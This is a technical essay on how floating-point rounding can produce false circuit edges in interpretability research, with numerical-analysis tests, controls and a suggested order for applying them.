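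Many rounding effects do not depend on the residual stream's axes. Rotating the stream would not fix softmax collapse or the coarse rounding of Pythia-70M's logits, because rotation leaves the logits unchanged.

The number format may still affect how large the outliers become. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that 6-billion-parameter models trained in fp16 lost more accuracy when later rounded to 8 bits than models trained in bf16. If a shortage of digits were the cause, the bf16 models should have lost more, because bf16 has fewer significand bits. They point instead to fp16's narrower range and to underflow. Their result is only indirect evidence about outliers, since *Beyond Outliers* reports that kurtosis does not predict accuracy loss from quantization across optimisers.

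Rotations during training can change what Adam does as well as how numbers round. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam when a rotation mixed all its parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that such rotations hardly worsened the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A researcher who saw only the GPT-2 result might blame rounding. Repeating the run with gradient descent would help separate the two explanations, because the path of gradient descent does not depend on the axes in exact arithmetic.

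## Tests from numerical analysis

Researchers can also check for rounding errors with tests from numerical analysis, which are more general than rotating the model. Kahan, who led the design of the IEEE 754 floating-point standard, compared five of these tests in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation* (2006). He concluded that none can reliably measure the effect of rounding on a program without a mathematical analysis of that program, but he still thought two or three were worth using.

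### Recomputing in higher precision

The simplest test is to repeat a calculation at higher precision. An interpretability result comes from two calculations, the model's and the researcher's, and repeating each one answers a different question.

To test the analysis for rounding error, a researcher can leave the forward pass unchanged, convert its outputs to float64, and repeat the subtractions, averages and eigenvector calculations. If an edge disappears, the original analysis created it. Running the model itself in float32 or float64 is a separate test, because it changes the computation being analyzed. An edge that survives the more precise analysis but disappears when the model runs at higher precision depends on the low-precision model's rounding, as the thresholding in Foerster's linear network did.

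Neither conversion restores digits already lost. If a float32 model produces the activations 1.2345 and 1.2371, saving them in bf16 rounds both to 1.234375, so their difference is 0 instead of 0.0026, even when computed in float64.

Casting a model to float64 may not convert all of its computation. *Numerical stability* recommends this cast for validation, and it takes one line of PyTorch. But many implementations explicitly convert to float32 inside normalization or attention, and those conversions still run after the cast.

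When the test works well, the differences shrink roughly in proportion to machine epsilon. A result that changes by 0.01 between bf16 and float32 should change by roughly 65,000 times less between float32 and float64. If it changes by another 0.01, float32 was not precise enough either.

### When several precisions agree on a wrong answer

Agreement between precisions is good evidence but not proof. Rump (1994), in *Verification Methods for Dense and Sparse Systems of Equations*, gives a famous counterexample:

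f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b), with a = 77,617 and b = 33,096.

An IBM S/370 mainframe gave 1.172603 in single precision and 1.17260394005317 in both double and extended precision. The true value is −0.827396. The terms before the last add up to exactly −2, but they reach about 8 × 10³⁶ individually, so the −2 is far below their last digit. On the S/370 they happened to cancel to zero in all three formats. That left only the last term, a/(2b), which each longer format computed more accurately.

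This coincidence depends on the arithmetic. When Cook (2019) ran the same expression on a modern computer, he got −1.9 × 10³⁰ in single precision, −1.2 × 10²¹ in double and 1.17 in quadruple. All three are wrong, but nobody comparing them would trust any of them. Rump (2010) gives another version that does mislead on IEEE 754 hardware:

f = 21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b).

With the same a and b, it gives 1.1726 in single, double and 80-bit extended precision, but the true value is again −0.827396. Quadruple precision would be enough here, because its 113 significand bits can hold all the large terms exactly.

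The formats used in deep learning can all give the same wrong answer too. Rump's *Addendum to "On recurrences converging to the wrong limit in finite precision"* describes a sequence that starts with 3 and 170 and continues with xₙ₊₁ = −256 + 131,072/(xₙ₋₁xₙ). In exact arithmetic, x₆ is zero and the next step divides by it, so the sequence has no limit. In bf16, fp16, float32 and float64, rounding makes x₆ nonzero, and the sequence settles near −254.

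People constructed these examples to defeat the test. Kahan thinks increasing precision is extremely likely to work in practice, and his main objection is that it can be slow.

Higher precision can also help locate where a calculation goes wrong. Kahan suggests dividing the program into stages, copying the low-precision variables into a high-precision version of the program at each stage, and finishing the calculation in that version. If switching at two successive stages gives very different final results, the harmful rounding happened between them. In a transformer, a researcher could run the first k layers in bf16 and the rest in float32, and see how an edge's strength changes with k.

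Sometimes the high-precision run has to use the same discrete choices as the low-precision one. For an SAE or a mixture-of-experts model, this means fixing which features or subnetworks are active. Otherwise, a single near tie could break differently in the two runs, and the resulting difference could look like a large rounding error.

### Changing the direction of rounding

IEEE 754 hardware can round every result up, down or towards zero instead of to the nearest number. Kahan recommends running the same program in each mode and comparing the results, and considers this the most useful of the five tests for the effort involved. It would show that Rump's second expression is unreliable in float64, where rounding every result up gives about 8,193 instead of the 1.17 from rounding to nearest. Rounding down also gives 1.17, so it is worth trying more than one direction.

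Kahan also used this test on a program that adds up a long series and keeps track of the digits lost along the way. The true total is 9,240. Rounding up or down changed the program's answer by only 2 × 10⁻¹². In another copy, a compiler's optimisation had deleted the code that tracks the lost digits. That copy gave 9,240.0000011 with ordinary rounding and 9,239.9999948 with rounding down, and with rounding up it ran for an extremely long time. Someone who does not know the true total can still tell from these results which copy is fragile.

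The test doesn't require guessing which operation is at fault. One of Kahan's programs takes the square root of a number 128 times and then squares the result 128 times, which should return the original number. In float64 it returns 0 for positive numbers below 1, and 1 for anything larger. When results are rounded up, it returns infinity for numbers above 1. Someone looking only for cancellation would miss this error, because the program contains no subtraction.

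Rounding everything in one direction can exaggerate the typical error, because errors with the same sign accumulate, as they did in FlashAttention. Some library functions rely on ordinary rounding and may fail in other modes, so Kahan advises shielding them from the change. NVIDIA's GPUs have no global rounding setting, so a researcher would usually have to run this test on a CPU.

Some calculations give wrong results that go undetected by every test that changes the rounding. One example, which Kahan adapted from Jean-Michel Muller, is the sequence xₙ₊₁ = 108 − (815 − 1,500/xₙ₋₁)/xₙ, with starting values 4 and 4.25. Its true limit is 5, but on ordinary hardware it converges to 100. The exact solution contains powers of 3 and 5. Rounding adds a tiny multiple of 100ⁿ, which grows 20-fold relative to 5ⁿ at each step and eventually dominates, whatever the direction of rounding. Ghost eigenvalues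 in Lanczos iteration arise in a similar way.

If the same sequence starts one step later, from 4.25 and 76/17, the computer has to round 76/17 because no binary format can hold it exactly. The correct limit for the rounded starting values is 100, so 100 is an error only if the reference computation starts from the exact fraction.

### Monte Carlo arithmetic and significant digits

*Monte Carlo arithmetic*, which Douglas Stott Parker developed in the 1990s, randomizes rounding. In its usual form, it replaces the result x of each operation with x + 2ᵉ⁻ᵗξ, where e is the exponent of x, t is the number of significand bits to imitate, and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½. With t = 24, the errors are about the size of float32 rounding errors. A researcher could set t to 8 to imitate bf16 on hardware that calculates in float32.

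Several tools do this or something similar. CADNA runs three copies of a calculation together and randomly rounds each result up or down. Verrou changes the rounding in a compiled program, so it doesn't need the source code. *Verificarlo* (Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit, 2015) describes a compiler of the same name that replaces the floating-point operations when it builds the program.

Repeated runs give each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The number of significant decimal digits is then about −log₁₀(σ/|μ|). Here is how that might look for two edges over five runs:

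| Edge | Scores in five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Significant digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0113, 0.0108, 0.0121, 0.0110, 0.0118 | 0.0114 | 0.0005 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.0004, −0.0003, 0.0009, 0.0001, −0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | None |

Edge A has one reliable digit, which is enough to show that it is positive and well above a threshold of 0.001. Edge B has none, and even its sign is uncertain, though both edges are measured with almost the same absolute precision. An edge whose true strength is zero never has significant digits, however precise the measurement, so circuit discovery should also compare σ with the threshold.

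Repeating a calculation with random rounding can be misleading if there are too few runs. Kahan solved the same pair of equations three times with ProSolveur, a program that uses three randomly rounded runs for each attempt. The correct value of the first unknown was 12,582,909. Twice the program reported about 12 or 13 million and marked the result as uncertain. The third time it reported 12,509,611 as accurate to every digit shown, although the error was 0.6 per cent. Only two rounding errors mattered, and each could go only two ways. The chance that both would repeat in all three runs of an attempt was therefore 1 in 16. With 20 runs, it would have been about 4 in a trillion.

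Even with many runs, a small spread shows only that the answer is insensitive to random errors. Muller's sequence would still converge to 100, and the result would appear to have many correct digits.

### Monte Carlo arithmetic on brain networks

Neuroscientists have used Monte Carlo arithmetic to test the edges of a network. In brain imaging, changing the operating system, the hardware or the number of parallel processes can substantially change the results, according to *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines*. *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks* (Kiar, Chatelain and colleagues, 2021) measured how much small rounding errors could change *structural connectomes*, maps of the connections between brain regions. Software estimates the paths of nerve fibres from a brain scan, and the weight of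 an edge is the number of estimated fibres between two regions.

The team used scans of 25 people, each scanned in two sessions, and split each scan into two usable halves. This gave 100 samples. They processed every sample with two standard programs, one deterministic and one probabilistic, and fixed the random seeds so that unperturbed runs were identical. They then used Verificarlo to perturb the last bit of the calculations. A *dense* setting perturbed most operations, including those in the linear algebra libraries, and a *sparse* setting perturbed only the code in Python and Cython, a compiled relative of Python. With 20 perturbed runs and one unperturbed run for each combination, they made 8,400 networks. (The methods section gives 10 runs for this part, but the total fits 20.)

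| Measure | Dense perturbation | Sparse perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Significant digits per edge, out of 15.7 | Close to the maximum for many edges | 3 or fewer on average |
| Score for telling people apart (0.82 without perturbation, 1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Significant digits in summary statistics of one person's network | Over 10, with one exception | 5 or fewer, sometimes less than 1 |
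| Increase in running time | 7 times | 1.2 times |

In the sparse setting, repeated runs on one scan often differed at least as much as scans of different people. The networks still carried enough information to tell people apart, and the distributions of the summary statistics across people were about the same in both settings. Kiar and colleagues conclude that large-scale structure is stable but individual edge weights are not. They recommend combining many perturbed runs instead of relying on one.

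The instability also affected a later analysis. The team trained a classifier on the networks of a separate set of 100 people to predict whether someone was overweight. Its accuracy ranged from 52 to 72 per cent, depending on which perturbed version of each network they used.

Surprisingly, perturbing fewer operations caused more variation. Kiar and colleagues suggest that errors spread evenly through a calculation tend to cancel. This explanation seems incomplete, because the dense setting also perturbed the Python and Cython code, and adding independent errors normally increases the total variance. The number of significant digits evidently depends on how the tool introduces noise as well as on the edge.

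Circuit edges may be more stable than fibre-tracing results. Fibre tracing involves many discrete steps, and a tiny error can probably send a fibre to a different region. Most operations in a transformer are smooth, and Khatri found that rounding noise hardly grew between its layers. But circuit discovery also has discrete steps, such as keeping the top k features or deleting edges below a threshold. A comparable experiment would repeat the whole discovery process about 20 times with different rounding, then report each edge's mean and spread, and how often the edge appeared in the circuit.

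### Using a different algorithm

Computing the same quantity by another method can expose an unstable formula that higher precision might not fix. The plain softmax program that returned NaN for scores of −1,000 and below would also fail in float64, because e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is too small for float64 to represent, but the stable version works even in float32. Such problems are common enough that Kloberdanz and colleagues found 252 code changes related to numerical stability in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

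An unstable formula can also give a plausible number. Rump solves x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0 in float64. The usual quadratic formula gives the root smaller in magnitude as −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, with no warning, but the correct value is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸. The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses digits to cancellation. Dividing 1 by the larger root avoids the subtraction and gives the right answer, so comparing the two methods would reveal the 25 per cent error.

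The natural test for activation directions is to compare the eigenvectors of a Gram matrix with the singular vectors from an SVD of the original activations. If the two methods agree on a direction with a small singular value, forming the Gram matrix did not destroy that direction, unlike in the float32 Läuchli example. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, comparing subspaces is better than comparing individual vectors.

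Gradients can be checked against *finite differences*, computed by moving an activation slightly in both directions and dividing the change in the output by the distance moved. The result is inaccurate if the step is too small, because of cancellation, or too large, because of the function's curvature. For second derivatives computed from differences between gradients, *Numerical stability* recommends steps of about 10⁻⁵ in float64, 10⁻³ in float32 and 0.1 in bf16. It gives the expected relative errors as about 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and 1 to 5 per cent, respectively. A disagreement of 3 per cent in bf16 therefore does not indicate a mistake in the gradient.

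Two algorithms can give the same wrong result if they share a faulty input. For example, an SVD of the data and an eigendecomposition of its Gram matrix will both reproduce the same sampling error.

### Residuals and backward error

A researcher can also check the answer by substituting it back into the equation. If a routine returns a unit vector v and a value λ as an eigenvector and eigenvalue of a matrix A, the *residual* is r = Av − λv, which would be zero if the answer were exact. Dividing the length of r by the norm of A gives the relative backward error, which should be close to machine epsilon.

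For a symmetric matrix, such as a covariance, some true eigenvalue is within ‖r‖ of λ, so a small residual guarantees an accurate eigenvalue. The eigenvector can still be inaccurate. Suppose A is diagonal with entries 1 and 1 + 10⁻¹², so its eigenvectors lie along the two axes. The vector (1, 1)/√2 is 45 degrees from both, but with λ = 1 + 5 × 10⁻¹³, its residual is only 5 × 10⁻¹³.

The researcher therefore has to look at the gap between eigenvalues too, as the Davis–Kahan bound implies. Netlib's *Further Details* adds that computed eigenvectors are almost always perpendicular to each other to nearly full precision, however far they are from the true ones, so a set of vectors can pass both checks and still point in the wrong directions.

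Computed error bounds are approximate. In a small example in Netlib's *Error Bounds for the Symmetric Eigenproblem*, the computed bound on the error of the largest eigenvalue is 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, but the true error is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The computed bound leaves out a factor that grows slowly with the size of the matrix.

When a matrix isn't symmetric, even the computed eigenvalues can be wrong. Researchers sometimes study the eigenvalues of such matrices, including the one that describes what an attention head copies. Rump tested a 17 × 17 matrix whose only eigenvalue is 1 and whose eigenvectors all lie along one line. MATLAB returned 17 different eigenvalues scattered around 1 and 17 eigenvectors, without a warning. The residual was 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the vectors were so nearly parallel that MATLAB computed the rank of the matrix they formed as 1. An error of size ε can move the eigenvalues of this matrix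 by about ε^(1/17), which is 0.12 in float64.

IMSL's *Error Analysis and Accuracy* gives the general rule, the *Bauer–Fike theorem*. The eigenvalue error is at most the size of the backward error times the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors. That condition number is 1 for a symmetric matrix, since its eigenvectors are perpendicular. Rump's matrix doesn't have enough independent eigenvectors for the theorem to apply. It is therefore useful to compute the condition number as well as the residual.

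The residual also has to be computed from the right matrix. For the Läuchli example's Gram matrix in float32, the direction (1, −1) has a residual of exactly 0 even though its computed eigenvalue is wrong. The routine is correct, but its input matrix already contains the error. Computing the residual from the original activations in float64 would reveal this error. Even a correct residual doesn't show which small directions to keep; a cutoff sweep is used to decide that.

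### Interval arithmetic and provable circuits

*Interval arithmetic* gives guaranteed limits instead of estimates. It replaces each number with a range that contains the true value, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. If the final range for an edge's strength is 0.011 to 0.012, rounding cannot have created the edge.

The ranges are often much too wide because interval arithmetic does not track how numbers are related. If x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1. For the quadratic equation above, the usual formula gives a range from −1.491 × 10⁻⁸ to −0.745 × 10⁻⁸. Rump warns that such a wide range does not show that a problem is sensitive, because the method may simply have overestimated the range. He also argues that simply replacing numbers with intervals in Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, fails even for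 small, well-conditioned random matrices.

Interval arithmetic overestimates rounding error more in deeper networks. Suppose each output of a layer adds up 1,024 inputs with weights of 1/32 or −1/32. Independent rounding errors in the inputs mostly cancel, so the error in each output is about the same size as the error in each input. Interval arithmetic must allow for the case where none cancel, so its ranges become 1,024/32 = 32 times wider at each layer. Ranges that start 10⁻¹⁶ wide would be about 100 wide after twelve layers, even without any nonlinear functions.

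Rump recommends computing mostly in ordinary floating point and using rigorous methods only to verify the result. He aims for verified algorithms that take at most about ten times as long as the best ordinary ones. In interpretability, this approach best suits the last steps of an analysis, such as the dot product of two stored vectors that gives an edge its weight. Rigorous methods can prove that a matrix is invertible, but generally not that it is singular, because an arbitrarily small change to a singular matrix can make it invertible. Likewise, they may prove that an eigenvalue is above zero or below some tiny limit, but usually not that it is exactly zero.

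Researchers have recently begun to prove claims about whole circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a circuit and the full network the same input and use a verification program, α-β-CROWN, to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a tolerance δ. The proof covers every input in a continuous region, whereas ordinary circuit discovery checks only a sample. A second kind of proof covers all the values the patched activations can take as the input varies within such a region. In tests on vision models, even infinitesimal changes could break circuits found by sampling.

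These guarantees do not by themselves cover floating-point error, because Hadad and colleagues define the network as a function of real numbers. In Szász and colleagues' terms, this is the theoretical network, not the deployed one. A separate bound on the rounding error could extend the guarantees to the deployed network. For example, if rounding changes the outputs of the network and the circuit by at most 0.001 each, then proving that the theoretical versions agree to within 0.098 guarantees that the deployed ones agree to within 0.1. A bound that small would be hard to prove for a large transformer, because the worst-case rounding error is much larger than the typical error.

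## Controls within interpretability and the order to use them

Tests from numerical analysis work on any program. Interpretability researchers can also use the network as its own control, for example by replacing an activation with a copy of itself or by running the same method on a network that has learned nothing. Each control catches only some errors.

### Patching in an unchanged copy

If a researcher replaces an activation with an exact copy of itself, the output should not change. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) and *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) both report a change of exactly zero in this check. Any other result means the patching code has a bug or something changed the rounding, such as saving the copy in a lower-precision format than the model uses.

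With deterministic kernels, the patched run repeats the same operations on the same numbers and has to match the original bit for bit, so a zero difference doesn't mean that the measurement is free of noise. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, therefore estimates the noise floor by moving each stored value up or down by half an ulp, the most that rounding to nearest could have changed it, and recomputing the effect. The real effects were 10 to 93 times as large as this floor, depending on the layer.

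A researcher can measure the noise floor of a single edge by patching in its value from a run of the same prompt at a different batch size. The two values differ only by rounding errors, so any effect on the output is noise. This test misses errors that both runs share, such as the bias from hardware that always rounds down.

Dividing by a small number also amplifies noise. *Encoded Early, Used Late* reports each effect as a fraction of the difference between two unpatched runs. If that difference were 0.02, noise of 0.01 would look like half the full effect. The study therefore excluded cases with a difference below 0.05, about a fifth of the total.

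### Rerunning at another batch size

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the effects of sets of neurons in bf16 models, then remeasured some of them at a different batch size. The largest discrepancy, which served as the noise floor, was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Neighbouring bf16 numbers can be 0.125 or 0.5 apart, so a single rounding step in a logit could account for either figure. An effect counted as an interaction between neurons only if it exceeded both three times the noise floor and 5 per cent of the full effect. Every batch also included an unmodified prompt as the baseline, which prevents a difference in batch size from being mistaken for an effect.

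Moving a prompt to another row of the batch, or adding padding, can also change the rounding. Padding is the riskier control because it shifts token positions unless the software corrects for it, and in some models that shift is a real change to the input.

Some rounding artifacts appear in every rerun. Salishev and colleagues got the same poor loss from Pythia-70M each time they ran it in bf16. Changing the batch size probably wouldn't reveal much either, since the logits would still move in steps of 8, but running the model in float32 exposes the problem immediately. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tested a larger Pythia model in both formats and kept the results separate, in effect treating them as two reference computations.

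Gradients need a separate check because they can be wrong even when the forward pass is fine. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared bf16 and float32 gradients in the first 12 layers of Gemma-4-12B. On five image prompts, their cosine similarity was between −0.20 and 0.37, so the two sets of gradients pointed in largely unrelated directions. Attribution scores computed from the bf16 gradients would probably be unreliable.

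The same study shows that artificial noise has to resemble rounding. The float32 gradients kept their direction, with a cosine of at least 0.99 in 20 runs, when the noise was added in proportion to each value, at about one part in ten million. Noise scaled to each token's typical value, which disturbed small values far more than rounding would, reversed the gradient for one prompt.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

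In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing interpretability methods in a similar way, by running the whole method on networks with random weights. If b out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

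Comparing trained models with randomly initialised ones removed some apparent findings. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly initialised versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings, and random layers pass it on. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of named places, and random layers reduced this only to 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so training had added something there.

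Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network unchanged but breaks the link between inputs and labels. This control detects a probe flexible enough to fit any labels, but it would not detect the problem with the sentiment probes, which used a real relationship between words and labels already in the input.

SAEs have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on randomised copies. Automatic descriptions of the features often scored about as well for the random networks, especially the larger ones. But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks kept responding to one or a few. Other methods separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked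 for 175 features directly in the coordinates of the activations and found none in two random networks and 11 in a third.

A random network is a poor control for rounding. Rounding errors depend on the size of the activations, and a random network usually lacks the large outliers and logit offsets that make rounding coarse in some trained models. An artifact caused by them would appear only in the trained network, so it would look like a mechanism created by training. Randomly rotating the trained model's activations has a similar drawback, because it spreads out the outliers.

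### Ablation at the model's own precision

Ablation means removing a structure and measuring the change in behaviour. If the reference model runs in bf16, the ablation should be run in bf16 too.

Removing almost any component changes the output a little, so the effect of removing a circuit should be compared with the effect of removing random components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* compared its attention heads with 120 random sets of heads from the same layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used random heads from outside the circuit. It also patched the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that followed the same rule with different words. If an effect survives this patch, it can't depend on the particular words in the prompt.

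The control ablation should also remove about as much of the activation as the ablation it is compared with. Suppose an activation vector of length 200 in 4,096 dimensions has a component of 20 along the proposed direction. Removing a random direction would typically take out a component of only about 3, so the proposed direction would probably look more important even if it had no special role. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore records how much each intervention changed.

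Ablation can also miss a real mechanism if the network has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to 0 changes nothing, because the other still carries the answer. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which shows that the network uses A. In a large network, a researcher may not know which components to test together or which values to set.

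### Networks with planted circuits

Models with known circuits provide a right answer to check a method against, which the controls above lack. Tracr compiles a short program written by the researcher into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of small trained transformers with known circuits. A method has made an identifiable error if it reports an edge outside the known circuit or misses one inside it.

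Planted circuits have exposed a weakness in how researchers score circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made edited copies of known circuits with the same number of edges. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its output and the full model's, then checked how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros in one InterpBench network, the worse circuit scored better in 72 per cent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one. The better-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored better in 1 per cent of comparisons.

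The same problem affects circuits that automatic methods find in ordinary language models. Even when activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the network, the worse of two circuits got the better score in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. This replacement changes the circuit's inputs, which affects some circuits more than others. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the normal activations in 100 selected cases, the better circuit got the better score in 96 of them.

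Higher numerical precision would not fix this scoring problem. A method can also pass on planted circuits and still fail on a language model because of rounding, since small networks may never produce activations as large. Researchers could test this directly by converting a planted network to bf16, enlarging its activations, and counting the false and missing edges that rounding causes.

### How much circuits change with the data

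Circuits also depend on the prompts used to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For a mean effect of 0.1, that is 0.05, slightly more than the 0.04 that rounding bf16 logits can add and thousands of times more than float32 rounding adds. Estimates from edge attribution patching were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

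They then ran EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, on three models and three tasks. They compared pairs of circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
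| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating new prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

New prompts should change a circuit about as much as resampling does, so the gap between those rows is surprising. The averages may not be fully comparable, and the paraphrasing row leaves out one of the three tasks. Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. In one model, a circuit for the Greater-Than task had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. These circuits had between 10 and 33 edges, so a few differing edges change the index a lot.

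*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that different circuits can do the same job. It extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using common and rare words and three separate samples of each kind. Circuits from two samples of the same kind had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model tested and 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion parameters). In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples. But a circuit from one sample had 99.0 to 101.7 per cent of its original accuracy when tested on another.

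Circuits for common and rare words also differed slightly more than circuits for the same kind of word, but this is weak evidence of two mechanisms because edges found only with rare words helped nearly as much on common ones. The team confirmed that the same tests could detect separate mechanisms by running them on small transformers it had trained, which did use different components for two rules.

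An edge can therefore pass every rounding test and still depend on the particular sample, or be one of several interchangeable routes. Keeping only the edges that recur helps. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five word groups recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the data, keep components that nearly always appear, drop those that nearly never do and make no decision about the rest. If each subset omits 90 per cent of the examples on average and the agreement threshold is 95 per cent, their formula guarantees the same decisions after any five examples are added, deleted or replaced. On GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer edges with the same accuracy or better. But the guarantee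 would also cover a rounding artifact that appears in every subset.

### Which tests expose which artifacts

The table below combines these controls with the numerical tests from earlier sections.

| Source of the misleading result | Tests that expose it | Tests that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the researcher's calculation | Repeating the analysis in float64 on the same activations | Identical reruns, an unchanged copy |
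| Different batch sizes for clean and patched runs | An unmodified prompt in every batch | Identical reruns, float64 analysis of the saved outputs |
| Inaccurate bf16 gradients | Float32 gradients, direct patching | Checks of the forward pass |
| Near-empty directions that whitening enlarged | A cutoff sweep, an SVD of the original activations | An unchanged copy |
| Arbitrary axes from nearly equal eigenvalues | Comparing subspaces, new data | Small residuals |
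| A mechanism that works through rounding | Running the model at higher precision | Float64 analysis, ablation in the original format |
| Structure that rounding caused during training | Retraining at higher precision with several seeds | Every test on the finished network alone |
| Too few prompts | New or resampled prompts | Higher precision |
| Structure already in the input or architecture | Random weights | Higher precision, new prompts |
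| Interference between unrelated features | Ablation on real text | Higher precision, checks that the edges add up |
| A wrong formula | Planted circuits, a second derivation | Higher precision |
| A real mechanism hidden by a backup | Ablating or fixing several components together | Ablating one component |

### An order for the tests

There is no established standard for which of these tests to run or when. The order below synthesizes the evidence so far. It starts with the tests that need fewer resources, and each step makes the next easier to interpret.

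1. Fix the reference computation, including the weights, formats, kernels and range of batch sizes.
2. Measure the noise floor for the same edge, prompts and score.
3. Change the precision of the analysis, then of the model, and compute the result with a second algorithm.
4. Sweep the cutoffs for eigenvalues and edges.
5. Test the structure causally in the reference model, against matched random structures and on new prompts.

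Running causal tests before measuring the noise floor would waste effort, because the researcher could not tell a small effect from noise. For SAE features, the second step also needs the ceiling and floor from retraining.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher studies how a bf16 model predicts "is" or "are". The reference is the bf16 forward pass at any batch size up to 16, with logits in float32. The researcher scores each edge by patching it on 400 prompts and averaging the absolute change in the difference between the two logits. One faint edge scores 0.033, above the graph's cutoff of 0.02. The table shows the steps leading to each of two possible verdicts on this edge.

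| Test | If the edge is an artifact | If the edge is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Patching in an unchanged copy | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute change from batch size alone | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Average effect in bf16, keeping the signs | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Average absolute effect in float32 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| Gradient-based estimate in float32 | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Signed score against cutoffs from 0.006 to 0.010 | Always below | Always above |
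| Removing the edge in bf16 while fixing a later head | 0.033 | 0.90 |
| Removing matched random edges in the same way | 0.030 to 0.034 | 0.030 to 0.034 |
| Removing the edge on 400 new prompts, with the head fixed | 0.032 | 0.87 |

Near the noise floor, a score that averages absolute values can't separate a real effect from a rounding artifact. Each prompt's rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier example of averaging, so even a useless edge scores about 0.032, and a real effect of 0.011 raises this only to 0.033. Averaging the signed values over 400 prompts gives a standard error of 0.002. The artifact's average of 0.001 is then indistinguishable from zero, while the real effect is more than five standard errors above zero. The float32 run also rules out larger effects that cancel between prompts.

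Removing the real edge has only a faint effect because a later attention head compensates. Fixing that head at its normal value raises the effect to 0.90. For the artifact, fixing each later head in turn never produces an effect above the noise.

If the signed effect stayed near 0.011 at every batch size in bf16 and passed the causal test there, but disappeared in float32, the edge would be a genuine mechanism that works through rounding and exists only in the bf16 model.
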